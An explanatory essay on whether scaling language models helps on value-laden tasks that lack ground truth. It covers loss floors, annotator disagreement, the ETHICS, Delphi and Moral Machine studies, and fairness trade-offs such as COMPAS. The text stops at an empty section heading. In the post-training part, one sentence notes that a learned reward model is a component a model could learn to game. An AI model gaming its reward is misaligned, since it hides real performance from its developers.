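# Does scale help on value-laden tasks with no ground truth?

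## Scaling laws, human labels and four meanings of a better answer

Large language models learn to predict text by training on very large collections of it. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write code and judge what people have written. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the field, most of the past decade's advances came from scaling up training, which means using larger models, more data and more computation. More recent gains have come from extra computation while a model answers. The gains are easiest to see on tasks with ground truth, meaning an answer that someone can establish independently of the judges' opinions. Examples include checking whether a sum is correct or whether a program passes its tests.

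Many of the tasks that people now give to language models have no ground truth, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, whether a hiring decision was fair, or whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. Competent people given the same text and instructions answer differently. Researchers disagree about whether scale helps on these tasks, partly over facts and partly over what "better" means. Some expect models to learn moral preferences as they learn other patterns, and to learn them better as they grow. Others hold that scale cannot settle the matter, because groups of people disagree about how to measure success. Still others would train models on the disagreement itself instead of on a single verdict.

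### A curve with a floor

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's performance, usually measured as loss, to its scale. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

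Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss falls as a power law when language models grow. Two years later a team at DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the form that most people now quote:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^a is the loss added by finite size, because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters predicts less well than an ideal predictor would. B/D^b is the loss added by finite data and a finite number of training steps. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. As N and D grow, both terms shrink towards zero, leaving E, which Hoffmann and colleagues identified with the entropy of natural text. Entropy measures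 how evenly answers are spread, and it is zero when all agree and highest when they divide equally.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points behind the original fit from a published figure and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is 1.974 nats per token. Model size accounts for 0.082 of this, data for 0.075, and E, the floor that scale cannot reduce, for the remaining 1.817. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the text would take roughly a hundred times the computation and lower the predicted loss to 1.886.

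The floor's exact height is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues had put E at 1.69, so the same set of experiments has yielded two rather different floors. The formula describes regularities within a family of experiments and isn't a law of nature, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens between the runs used for fitting and the runs being predicted. In *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey of more than 50 studies, Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) found that the laws carry over imperfectly between architectures and training methods, and that performance sometimes gets worse before it improves. There has been some progress in theory, though. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*,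 Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used only two statistical properties of the text to predict how fast loss falls with more data.

Current models are fairly close to the estimated floor. In one test setting, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates an irreducible loss of about 0.593 bits per byte (not comparable with 1.817, which is in a different unit). The best public model in the comparison has a loss of 0.638, a gap of about 7% if the extrapolation is right.

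### Why the floor includes disagreement

Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss, so their loss stays at 0.693 nats per toss. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) makes the general point that even an omniscient predictor has a loss above zero when the outcome is uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already interpreted scaling curves as the intrinsic entropy of the data plus a distance between the model and the true distribution.

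Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the relation as an exact identity:

loss = H(Y|X) + KL(P‖Q)

X is the input, Y is the answer, and H(Y|X) is the entropy of the answer given the input. P stands for the true frequencies of the answers and Q for the model's probabilities. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the extra loss from any mismatch between P and Q, and it is zero only when they agree. Scale reduces the KL term but does not change H(Y|X).

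Now let X be a comment together with the question "is this toxic?", and let Y be the answer of a randomly chosen person. H(Y|X) then measures how much people's answers vary. The E that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted covers text of every kind, and presumably most of it comes from unpredictability unrelated to values, such as what a novelist will name a character. But the identity holds for each question separately, so on a contested question, people's disagreement sets the floor on the loss.

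If 60% of people call the comment toxic and the training data preserve that fact, a larger model should get closer to outputting 0.6, because shrinking the KL term means matching the distribution of labels more closely. But no amount of scale will turn the 60% into 100%, because the other 40% of people disagree.

Majumdar divides the floor into two parts. The resolvable part comes from missing information that somebody could supply, such as a document or a clarification of an ambiguous specification. The subjective part comes from questions whose correct answer depends on the reader or the cultural moment, and more context never removes it. Arithmetic has neither part, factual questions have only the resolvable one, and creative writing and open-ended advice have both. Majumdar's evidence is that the top scores on most writing benchmarks cluster well below the maximum, whereas when top scores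 cluster on mathematics benchmarks, they are nearly perfect. A ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would a weakness common to all the leading models, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The boundary between the resolvable and subjective parts is also less firm than it looks in the algebra. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable because a developer can put them into the input, but counts dependence on the reader as subjective, even though the reader's identity can go into the input too. How much of the floor is permanent therefore depends on whether the question is "is this toxic?" or "would this person find it toxic?".

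### Where a label comes from

Dataset creators first write guidelines, which might define hate speech and explain how to treat doubtful cases. Annotators, who may be paid or unpaid, follow these guidelines to label examples or compare answers. Several annotators judge each example. The creators then aggregate the judgments, which means using a rule to combine them into one label, score or ranking. The usual rule is a majority vote, which produces the majority label.

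Majority voting treats dissent as noise. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) instead take the share of annotators who choose a label as the probability that a person would choose it. This assumes that the annotators represent the population they come from. When the share is used as a training target, it is called a soft label. They worked with posts labelled for hate speech or emotion, and with pairs of chatbot answers that annotators had compared for helpfulness. To isolate the hard cases, they picked examples where at least two annotators rejected the majority label and the dissenters made up between a third and a half of the panel. From here on, a "contested item" is, similarly, an example on which a large minority of careful annotators reject the majority label.

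Researchers often can't do this. Ni and colleagues point out that repeated labels and information about who gave them are usually missing. If a dataset's makers publish only the majority label, nobody who trains on it can tell a unanimous vote from a narrow one.

### Six votes to four

If six of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the majority label is "toxic", and it matches a randomly chosen annotator's label 60% of the time.

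Suppose a model outputs a probability of 0.6 that the comment is toxic. Its loss on a randomly drawn annotator is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that annotator's answer. Six times in ten this is −ln 0.6, or 0.511, and four times in ten it is −ln 0.4, or 0.916. The average is 0.673 nats, which is the entropy of a 6-to-4 split and the lowest expected loss any output can achieve. A model that outputs 0.95 has a loss of 0.051 on the six annotators who say the comment is toxic and 2.996 on the four who say it isn't, for an average of about 1.23. The difference between the two averages, 0.556, is the KL term.

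| Model's probability of "toxic" | Expected loss over the ten annotators | Loss against the majority label | Agrees with the majority label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.511 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 1.229 | 0.051 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.754 | 0.916 | No |

If any probability above 0.5 counts as "toxic", the models at 0.60 and 0.95 both score 100% against the majority label. The model in the last row, at 0.40, gets the majority label wrong but still predicts the ten people's labels much better than the model at 0.95.

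Discarding the votes also lowers the minimum possible loss. When the dataset records only "toxic", the target has zero entropy and the best possible output is 1.0, so more training lowers the loss by pushing the model away from 0.6. A falling loss curve can therefore mean that a model is learning how people disagree or learning to ignore their disagreement, depending on whether the dataset includes the votes.

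The split itself is also inexact, so on contested items the majority label depends partly on which annotators happened to be working. If 60% of the population would call an item toxic, a new panel of ten would produce a majority for "not toxic" about one time in six and a tie about one time in five. With a panel of three, "not toxic" would win about 35% of the time.

### From base model to assistant

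A base model is the product of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. The scaling law above describes this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training runs of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A base model continues text, and it may treat an instruction as a passage to continue. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that a base model reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately, including toxic ones. Any probability it assigns to "toxic" therefore reflects the people who wrote that text, and their views on what is toxic may be split quite differently from those of ten annotators working from guidelines.

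Post-training is all training after pre-training, and it commonly starts with instruction tuning. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to produce such responses. This is a form of supervised fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. The loss is generally of the same kind as in pre-training, but the targets now come from the collected responses. If a response calls a comment toxic without indicating that others would object, it leaves out disagreement just as a majority label does.

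In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank several responses to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which response people would prefer. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook (Verma, 2026), calls the reward model a learned judge. Disagreement among annotators enters at the ranking step, and its effect depends on how the reward model combines their choices.

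Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the learned judge with a program, which compares the final answer with the known one for mathematics and runs the tests for code. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that one advantage of this change is removing a component that models could learn to game. But the method needs something to check. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that Arcee, the company that developed the model Trinity Large, prefers verifiable rewards where objective checks exist and falls back on a learned reward model for prompts without clean ground truth. Prompts about toxicity and fairness are in the second group. A developer could write a program that compares a model's verdict with a stored majority label, but it would verify only that the model agrees with most of the annotators.

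### What "better" can mean

Suppose someone reports that a larger model handles the toxic comment better than its predecessor. "Better" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A better answer could mean one that matches the majority label more often. Most evaluations measure this, typically with accuracy or with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. This measure suits decisions such as moderation, where a moderator has to either remove a comment or leave it up. But it treats a 6-to-4 vote the same as a unanimous one. Ni and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the majority label with complete confidence on an item where people split 60/40. The prediction is correct and has no calibration error as a forecast of the majority label, but it leaves out what four in ten people think.

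Or the model might match the spread of human answers more closely. Ni and colleagues use two measures of this, because either one alone can mislead. The first is the correlation, across many items, between the variance of the human answers and the variance implied by the model's probabilities. It shows whether the model can identify the items people will disagree about. But if 40% of annotators say yes to one item and 50% to another, and the model outputs 10% and 20%, the correlation is perfect even though the model badly understates the disagreement. Shares of 20% and 80% also have the same variance, even though the majorities are opposite. The second measure is the average gap between the model's probability and the human share. For the toxic comment, the model that outputs 0.95 has a gap of 0.35.

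The spread of answers depends on which people were sampled, so a better answer can also mean one that matches a named group's view. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2024) defines the quality of a model's output relative to a population and a task, so any metric is only a proxy for quality as those people would see it. Suppose that five of the ten annotators belong to the group that the comment mocks, that all five called it toxic, and that only one of the other five agreed. The overall share is still 0.6, but a model given each annotator's group can output 1.0 for the mocked group and 0.2 for the others, which lowers the expected loss from 0.673 to 0.250. More than half of the apparent floor on the loss therefore came from not knowing who was answering. The model would predict each group better, but a platform that must apply one rule to everybody would still have to decide whose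 answer to follow.

Finally, a model might reason better, whatever verdict it reaches. It might notice that the comment quotes an insult in order to condemn it, get the relevant facts right, or give the same answer when only the names change. Two philosophers who disagree about a dilemma can each recognise that the other's argument is far better than that of a student who shares their own conclusion. This kind of improvement is the hardest of the four to measure. A checker can go through a mathematical proof step by step, and can check some parts of a moral argument in a similar way, such as its factual claims and whether it treats like cases alike. People have to grade the rest without regard to whether they like the conclusion, and they will disagree about the grades too. Counting votes doesn't solve this, because even if a model's argument were good enough to change the minds of the six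 people who called the comment toxic, its verdict would still count as an error against the label they had already given.

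## The case that scale helps: moral preferences can be learned like other patterns

The case for scale starts from the fact that people's answers to a moral question can be measured even when the question has no ground truth. There is no ground truth about whether a driverless car with failed brakes should hit a child or a pensioner, but a survey can establish how many people would spare the child. People express approval and disapproval in patterns throughout the text that models train on, including complaints, apologies, obituaries and advice columns. A model will be bad at continuing a story in which a man reads his sister's diary unless it has learned that people usually object to this, and it can learn that without anyone settling whether they are right to object.

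The argument holds even when people disagree, because a 60/40 split is itself a pattern that a larger model can learn. It requires only that moral opinion be regular enough to predict, not that moral truths exist or that people will come to agree. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews some evidence of this regularity. In one study, larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. In another, researchers could read moral categories off a model's internal activity with a simple linear rule, which suggests that models can form such categories without moral instruction. The paper also cites models whose judgments of concrete cases don't fit the principles they state.

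However, this argument only covers what a model can predict about people. When asked for its own verdict, the model may answer differently, because post-training also shapes that answer. A model could correctly predict what most people in Japan would choose and still give a different answer as its own.

### ETHICS and Delphi

An early test of the idea was ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday right and wrong. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Britain to write scenarios, had other workers relabel them, and threw out those with low agreement. They took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. They included only posts with at least 100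 votes and 95% agreement among voters.

On these items, scale helped. BERT-base, the smallest of the fine-tuned language models, averaged 51.6% (random guessing gets 24.2%). BERT-large, which has more parameters, averaged 56.1%. RoBERTa-large, which has BERT-large's architecture but about ten times its training data, averaged 68.0%. The extra data therefore raised the average more than the extra parameters did. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, averaged only 39.3%, but it had just a few examples in its prompt to work from.

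Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 everyday scenarios on which the Reddit voters had split, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about the clear ones. The score was the chance that a model shows more uncertainty on a randomly chosen contested scenario than on a randomly chosen clear one, so random guessing would get 50%. RoBERTa-large got 69% and BERT-large 58%. ALBERT-xxlarge had the best average on the main benchmark, 71.0%, but got 56% on this test, so doing well on the clear cases evidently didn't make a model good at identifying the contested ones.

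In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, published a year later, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples held back from training, it matched the crowdsourced label 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a model about sixteen times its size. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models need explicit moral teaching, which suggests that scale alone is not enough.

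General progress has since made models better at matching majority labels. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the strongest open model agreed with the human majority on 86% of ethical judgments, while the human annotators' own agreement was 88%. The models often gave different moral grounds for the same verdict, however. According to Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's survey of 69 papers, most of this literature also measures how well models match people on carefully chosen scenarios.

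Delphi drew heavy criticism after its makers put it online and visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts out of it. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and as wasteful only at $15 billion. A defender of scale can reply that hardly anybody thinks $15 million is okay, so the verdict is a bad prediction of the kind a larger model should fix.

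The objections in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) are harder to dismiss. Delphi's makers called it a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it reports what people think. The critics replied that it was really "an inconsistent model of normative ethics", because someone who asks about an act and reads "it's wrong" is being told that the act is wrong, not what people think of it. They added that Delphi can approximate only the judgments of the population that supplied its training data, and that averaging existing opinions cannot replace debate and negotiation. These objections are all compatible with the claim that scale improves prediction, but they count against treating the predictions as decisions.

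### Forty million decisions about a car

ETHICS removed disagreement before testing, so its results provide little evidence about contested questions. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, which kept disagreement in, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors saw a car with failed brakes and clicked on the outcome they preferred. They gathered 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

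The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned who was at risk: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, women or men, young or old, fit or less fit, higher or lower social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

The analysis reduces each factor to one number, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). The AMCE for age is the probability that a young group survives minus the probability that an elderly group does, averaged over all the other factors. The website set these at random, so they don't distort the comparison. An AMCE of 0 means a factor made no difference, and 1 or −1 means it decided every case. Awad and colleagues found an AMCE of 0.49 for age. If every such dilemma spares exactly one of the two groups, the young survived about 74.5% of the time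 and the elderly 25.5%. Together, the nine AMCEs form a vector, a kind of moral profile of everyone who took part.

A language model can take the same test in words. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, described each dilemma as "Case 1" and "Case 2", asked the model which was better for autonomous driving, and discarded answers that chose neither. This yields nine AMCEs for the model. The distance between model and humanity is then the ordinary Euclidean one:

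D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

where m₁ to m₉ are the model's AMCEs and h₁ to h₉ the human ones.

### Takemoto's scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) ran this test on 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some are successive versions of the same model, or the same model with extended reasoning on and off. Each standard model judged 10,000 dilemmas, and each reasoning model judged 5,000.

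Distance (D) fell as the number of parameters (S) rose, roughly as D ∝ S^(−0.10). At that rate, ten times the parameters reduces the distance by about 21%, and a thousand times the parameters cuts it roughly in half. In the simplest of Takemoto's regressions that allow for model family, a typical 1-billion-parameter model has a distance of about 1.39 and a typical 1,000-billion-parameter model has a distance of 0.71. Halving the distance again would take another factor of a thousand, if the curve continued.

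The trend may not continue. The power law has an R² of 0.50, so size accounts for half of the variation in the logarithm of distance. A logarithmic curve fits almost as well, with an R² of 0.47. None of the curves that Takemoto compared includes a floor like the E in the scaling law for text, so we can't tell from the fit whether distance would approach zero or level off above it.

Extended reasoning, which is computation spent while answering, also reduced the distance, and it helped small models more than large ones (p = 0.024 for the interaction). The fitted coefficients imply that reasoning cuts the distance by about 30% at 1 billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and that the benefit disappears at around 550 billion. They also imply that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the distance by about 24% for standard models but only 14% for reasoning models.

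### What else could produce the curve

A model that answers every dilemma by tossing a coin has nine AMCEs of zero, so its distance from people is the length of the human vector. That length is between 1.1 and 1.2, based on the rounded human values in bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*. The typical model on the fitted curve needs somewhere between 5 and 11 billion parameters to get that close to people. Below that size, the curve mostly shows models improving from worse than a coin toss to about as good as one.

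Small models may be misreading the question. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2, an older Google model, why it had saved the smaller group, it often answered that fewer people would die. In the AMCE, this appears as a preference for saving fewer lives, but it looks much more like a counting error. Counting has ground truth, and larger models do it better. Some of the improvement with size could therefore come from better reading comprehension rather than better knowledge of moral preferences. The reasoning result would fit this, since working through a dilemma step by step should help most when a model would otherwise misread it. Misreading is a weaker explanation for the results of the largest models, whose choices are clearly closer to people's than coin flips would be.

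Developers may well put more work into post-training their largest models, which would make size look more powerful than it is. Takemoto controlled for model family, release date and extended reasoning, and still found an effect of size. The family control removes some of the differences between developers, but it has only five groups, one of which is an "other" group that combines GPT, Claude and Mistral models. Release date had no significant effect (p = 0.76), but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to appear. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outside estimates, because their developers don't publish them. No control covers differences in post-training between the small and large models of one family. Ruling those out would take an experiment in which only size varied, which Takemoto considers impractical at the scale of current models.

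Post-training and other changes between versions can affect the distance as much as a thousandfold change in size does on the fitted curve. In bin Ahmad and Takemoto's measurements, the distance was 0.8 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and doubled to 1.6 for Llama 3.1 at the same size.

The human vector used as the target averages the answers of everyone who chose to take part on the website, most of them from Western countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their answers. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster and stronger in the "Southern" one, which also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. If one group had an AMCE of 0.2 for age and another of equal size had 0.8, a model at 0.5 would match the average exactly but be 0.3 away from each group. However, none of the six personal characteristics the team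 examined, including gender, income and religiosity, reversed the direction of any preference, so the average usually has the right direction even if its strength doesn't match any particular person's.

Measuring distance from an average also penalises firm principles. On the same rounded values, a person who always saves the larger group and is otherwise indifferent is about 1.0 from the human vector, hardly closer than the coin. Many large models also have firmer preferences than people do. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that GPT-4 had AMCEs above 0.9 for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, where the human values are about 0.6. A short distance shows that a model's choices resemble those of a very large crowd, but it isn't obvious that anyone wants this from a moral adviser.

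### Other models, other countries

The closest thing to a replication is the earlier study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto, which covered 52 models. Among the open models, size and distance from human preferences had a rank correlation of −0.54, compared with −0.73 in the later, larger study. The two studies are not independent, because they share an author, a method and a human target. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used different moral data to compare 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Better-performing models tended to be larger, but several small models beat larger ones from other families, the best model had 27 billion parameters, and increasing size didn't reliably close the gaps between languages. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models moved further from its human baseline as they became more capable.

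The tests most relevant to the worry about averages compare models with separate countries. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) translated Moral Machine dilemmas into 107 languages and compared 19 models with people's preferences in the countries where each language is spoken. They used the six factors about who is at risk and measured each as a share between 0 and 1, so their distances aren't comparable with Takemoto's. Only two Llama models with 70 billion parameters and one with 8 billion had distances below 0.6. GPT-4o Mini did worst, mainly because it gave all-or-nothing answers where people were divided.

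Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, used the same dilemmas and measure for 20 countries. Before they applied their own method, the seven main models had these average distances:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average distance from a country's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | 0.495 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 0.638 |
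| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 | 0.575 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 0.454 |
| Magistral-Small | 24 | 0.403 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.849 |

The rank correlation between size and distance in this table is exactly zero. Seven models from five families are too few to refute a trend across 75, and the comparison is messy because the 70-billion-parameter model ran in a compressed, lower-precision form and the measure favours models that give less extreme answers. Still, the same Llama model was among the closest to people in the worldwide comparison by bin Ahmad and Takemoto, and here it is the furthest away. Its standing depends heavily on how researchers pose the dilemmas and whose answers they use as the target. Dao-Sy and colleagues also ran two sizes of Qwen2.5. The 14-billion-parameter model was slightly further from people than the 7-billion-parameter model in one set of runs (0.468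 against 0.449) and slightly closer in another (0.403 against 0.423).

A defender of scale could reply that models give verdicts in these tests, and that a large model might do better if told whose opinion to predict. The evidence on this is thin. Adding a paragraph describing each country's values barely changed Phi-4's score, from 0.454 to 0.452. Dao-Sy and colleagues improved it to 0.346 by combining the model's answers under four personas built from survey data on the country, then pulling each answer towards the country's running average. But giving the two Qwen2.5 models the wrong country's profile made their results only slightly worse, so most of the gain probably came from making the answers less extreme. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) likewise found that models largely fail to differentiate between cultures in moral trade-offs.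 The one hint in favour of scale is that the wrong profile worsened the 14-billion-parameter model's score by about 0.02 and the 7-billion-parameter model's by at most 0.003, which is what would happen if the larger model were making more use of what it had learned about each country.

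## The case that scale cannot settle it: groups disagree about the measure

Takemoto's scaling law measures distance from human preferences, so its result depends on whose preferences those are. Diaz and Madaio, two researchers at Google, think scaling laws in general have this problem. Different groups may want a model scored in conflicting ways, and making the model bigger can't settle which one to use.

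### Quality and its stand-in

The argument starts from the premise that a metric only stands in for the quality people care about, which nobody can observe directly. For example, autocomplete is good if it helps someone write, but developers can only record things like writing time, the number of edits and the number of suggestions accepted. Suggestions that suit a text message may also be useless in a scientific paper.

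A metric consists of a formula and a sample of data. The formula reflects a judgment about what matters, even in ordinary next-token prediction. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that the usual loss ignores whether the correct token ranks above the other candidates, which is what matters when a program always outputs the top one. The sample determines whose writing or ratings the formula is applied to.

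### From more data to more conflict

Diaz and Madaio then make a four-part claim. The first part is that a metric reflects whoever is in the evaluation data, meaning the examples used for testing. A crawl of the web contains little from people who rely on radio for news, or whose language has few websites. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a benchmark built from regional exams, similarly warns that some of its questions concern disputed events or religious and political positions, and that scoring models against one fixed answer penalises minority views.

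Larger samples contain more groups. If a community makes up one in 10,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including any of its members, and a sample of 100,000 almost certainly includes some. Real datasets grow less evenly, since a product's early users differ from its later ones, but Diaz and Madaio still expect the number of groups to rise. This claim fits deployed systems, which gain users as they spread, better than it fits scaling-law research, where researchers commonly keep the test set fixed while they enlarge the model and its training data.

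Third, Diaz and Madaio argue that groups can want incompatible metrics. This differs from the familiar finding that a system works worse for some people, such as speech recognition that makes more errors with speakers of African-American Language, because in that case everyone agrees that errors are bad. They cite Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who compared nearly a hundred statements of AI ethics and found broad agreement on fairness and transparency but wide differences over what these values require in practice. They also cite work by Sambasivan and colleagues in India, where fairness involves caste and religion in ways that Western measures don't capture.

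The last part of the argument is that the risk of conflict grows with the data. Ten groups form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so even if any two groups rarely conflict, some conflict becomes almost certain. That conflict may still be minor or affect few people, since a community that makes up one in 10,000 people makes up the same share of a larger sample. But because the community is so small, the average score hardly changes when a model gets worse for it. Diaz and Madaio therefore suggest looking at the worst-served group, judged by its own values.

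Their evidence that such harm already happens is weaker. They cite several findings from 2021 that larger models were more toxic, less truthful or worse at detecting biased language. Those studies scored every model on one fixed measure, so they show that some scores fell with size but don't show that groups' measures conflicted. The models are also several generations old.

### The curse of multilinguality

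Diaz and Madaio think the values of different communities may compete within a model as languages do in the "curse of multilinguality". When a model of limited size learns more languages, the languages compete for its parameters and its performance on each can fall, usually most in those with little training text.

The curse turns out to be mild. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

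L = L∞ + A·K^0.11/N^a + B·K^(−0.04)/D^b

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with K, the number of languages, added. D now counts the training tokens for each language, and L∞ is the floor. The positive exponent on K means that extra languages use up some of the model's capacity. The negative one means that training on some languages improves performance on others, so each needs slightly less text of its own. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text. This takes about 3.8 times the computation, slightly less than training four separate models that each cover a quarter of the languages. However, Longpre and colleagues estimated that Urdu and Pashto interfered with all the other languages they considered.

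Models that learn from several kinds of data, such as text and images, show a similar pattern. Diaz and Madaio cite research on these models as another case of competition, but Sengupta and colleagues summarise the same research as showing that the competition occurs in small models and is replaced by mutual benefit as models grow.

Diaz and Madaio reply that remedies for the curse of multilinguality need a well-defined set of languages and a metric for each, and that neither exists for the countless groups with different values. The analogy to languages understates their case. Learning Swahili doesn't make a Hindi sentence wrong, so a big enough model can handle both. But if one group wants a comment removed and another wants it left up, a bigger model still can't satisfy both.

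Diaz and Madaio prefer smaller systems designed with particular communities. Town halls, focus groups and design workshops can help people work through conflicts of values, but these methods were developed for small groups, and it is unclear how to use them for a system with a global public. Communities might also choose for themselves what goes on the vertical axis of a scaling curve. Even with local systems, people within each community would still disagree, and Diaz and Madaio acknowledge that some groups' values are toxic.

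### Two groups and one risk score

Fairness is the clearest case of conflicting measures, because researchers have defined the measures mathematically and proved that they conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. It reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both statements held in data on 6,150 defendants from a Florida county, and that the gap ProPublica found can result from equally reliable ratings when the groups reoffend at different rates.

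Her proof uses four quantities. The base rate (p) is the share of a group who will reoffend. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The miss rate, or false negative rate (FNR), is the share of reoffenders the program fails to flag. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

Suppose a program has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates are 50% and 20%.

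| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders missed | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In general, a group of n people contains pn reoffenders, and the program flags pn(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all the flags, so the number of mistaken flags is pn(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who won't reoffend gives

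FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups, and their product is 0.2. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rates have to be 20% and 5%.

A developer can equalise the false positive rates, but only if flags stop being equally reliable in both groups. If the program flagged 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups and still caught 80% of reoffenders, group B would have 160 correct flags and 160 mistaken ones. A flag would then mean an 80% chance of reoffending in group A and a 50% chance in group B, and a judge would have reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the group.

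In the COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and miss rates had been equal for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. The first of their three conditions is calibration, which requires that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 reoffend in each group, and likewise for every other score. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-reoffenders do too. All three can hold only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect, and they can hold approximately only if one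 of these is close to true. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a human judge's.

### What perfect prediction would leave open

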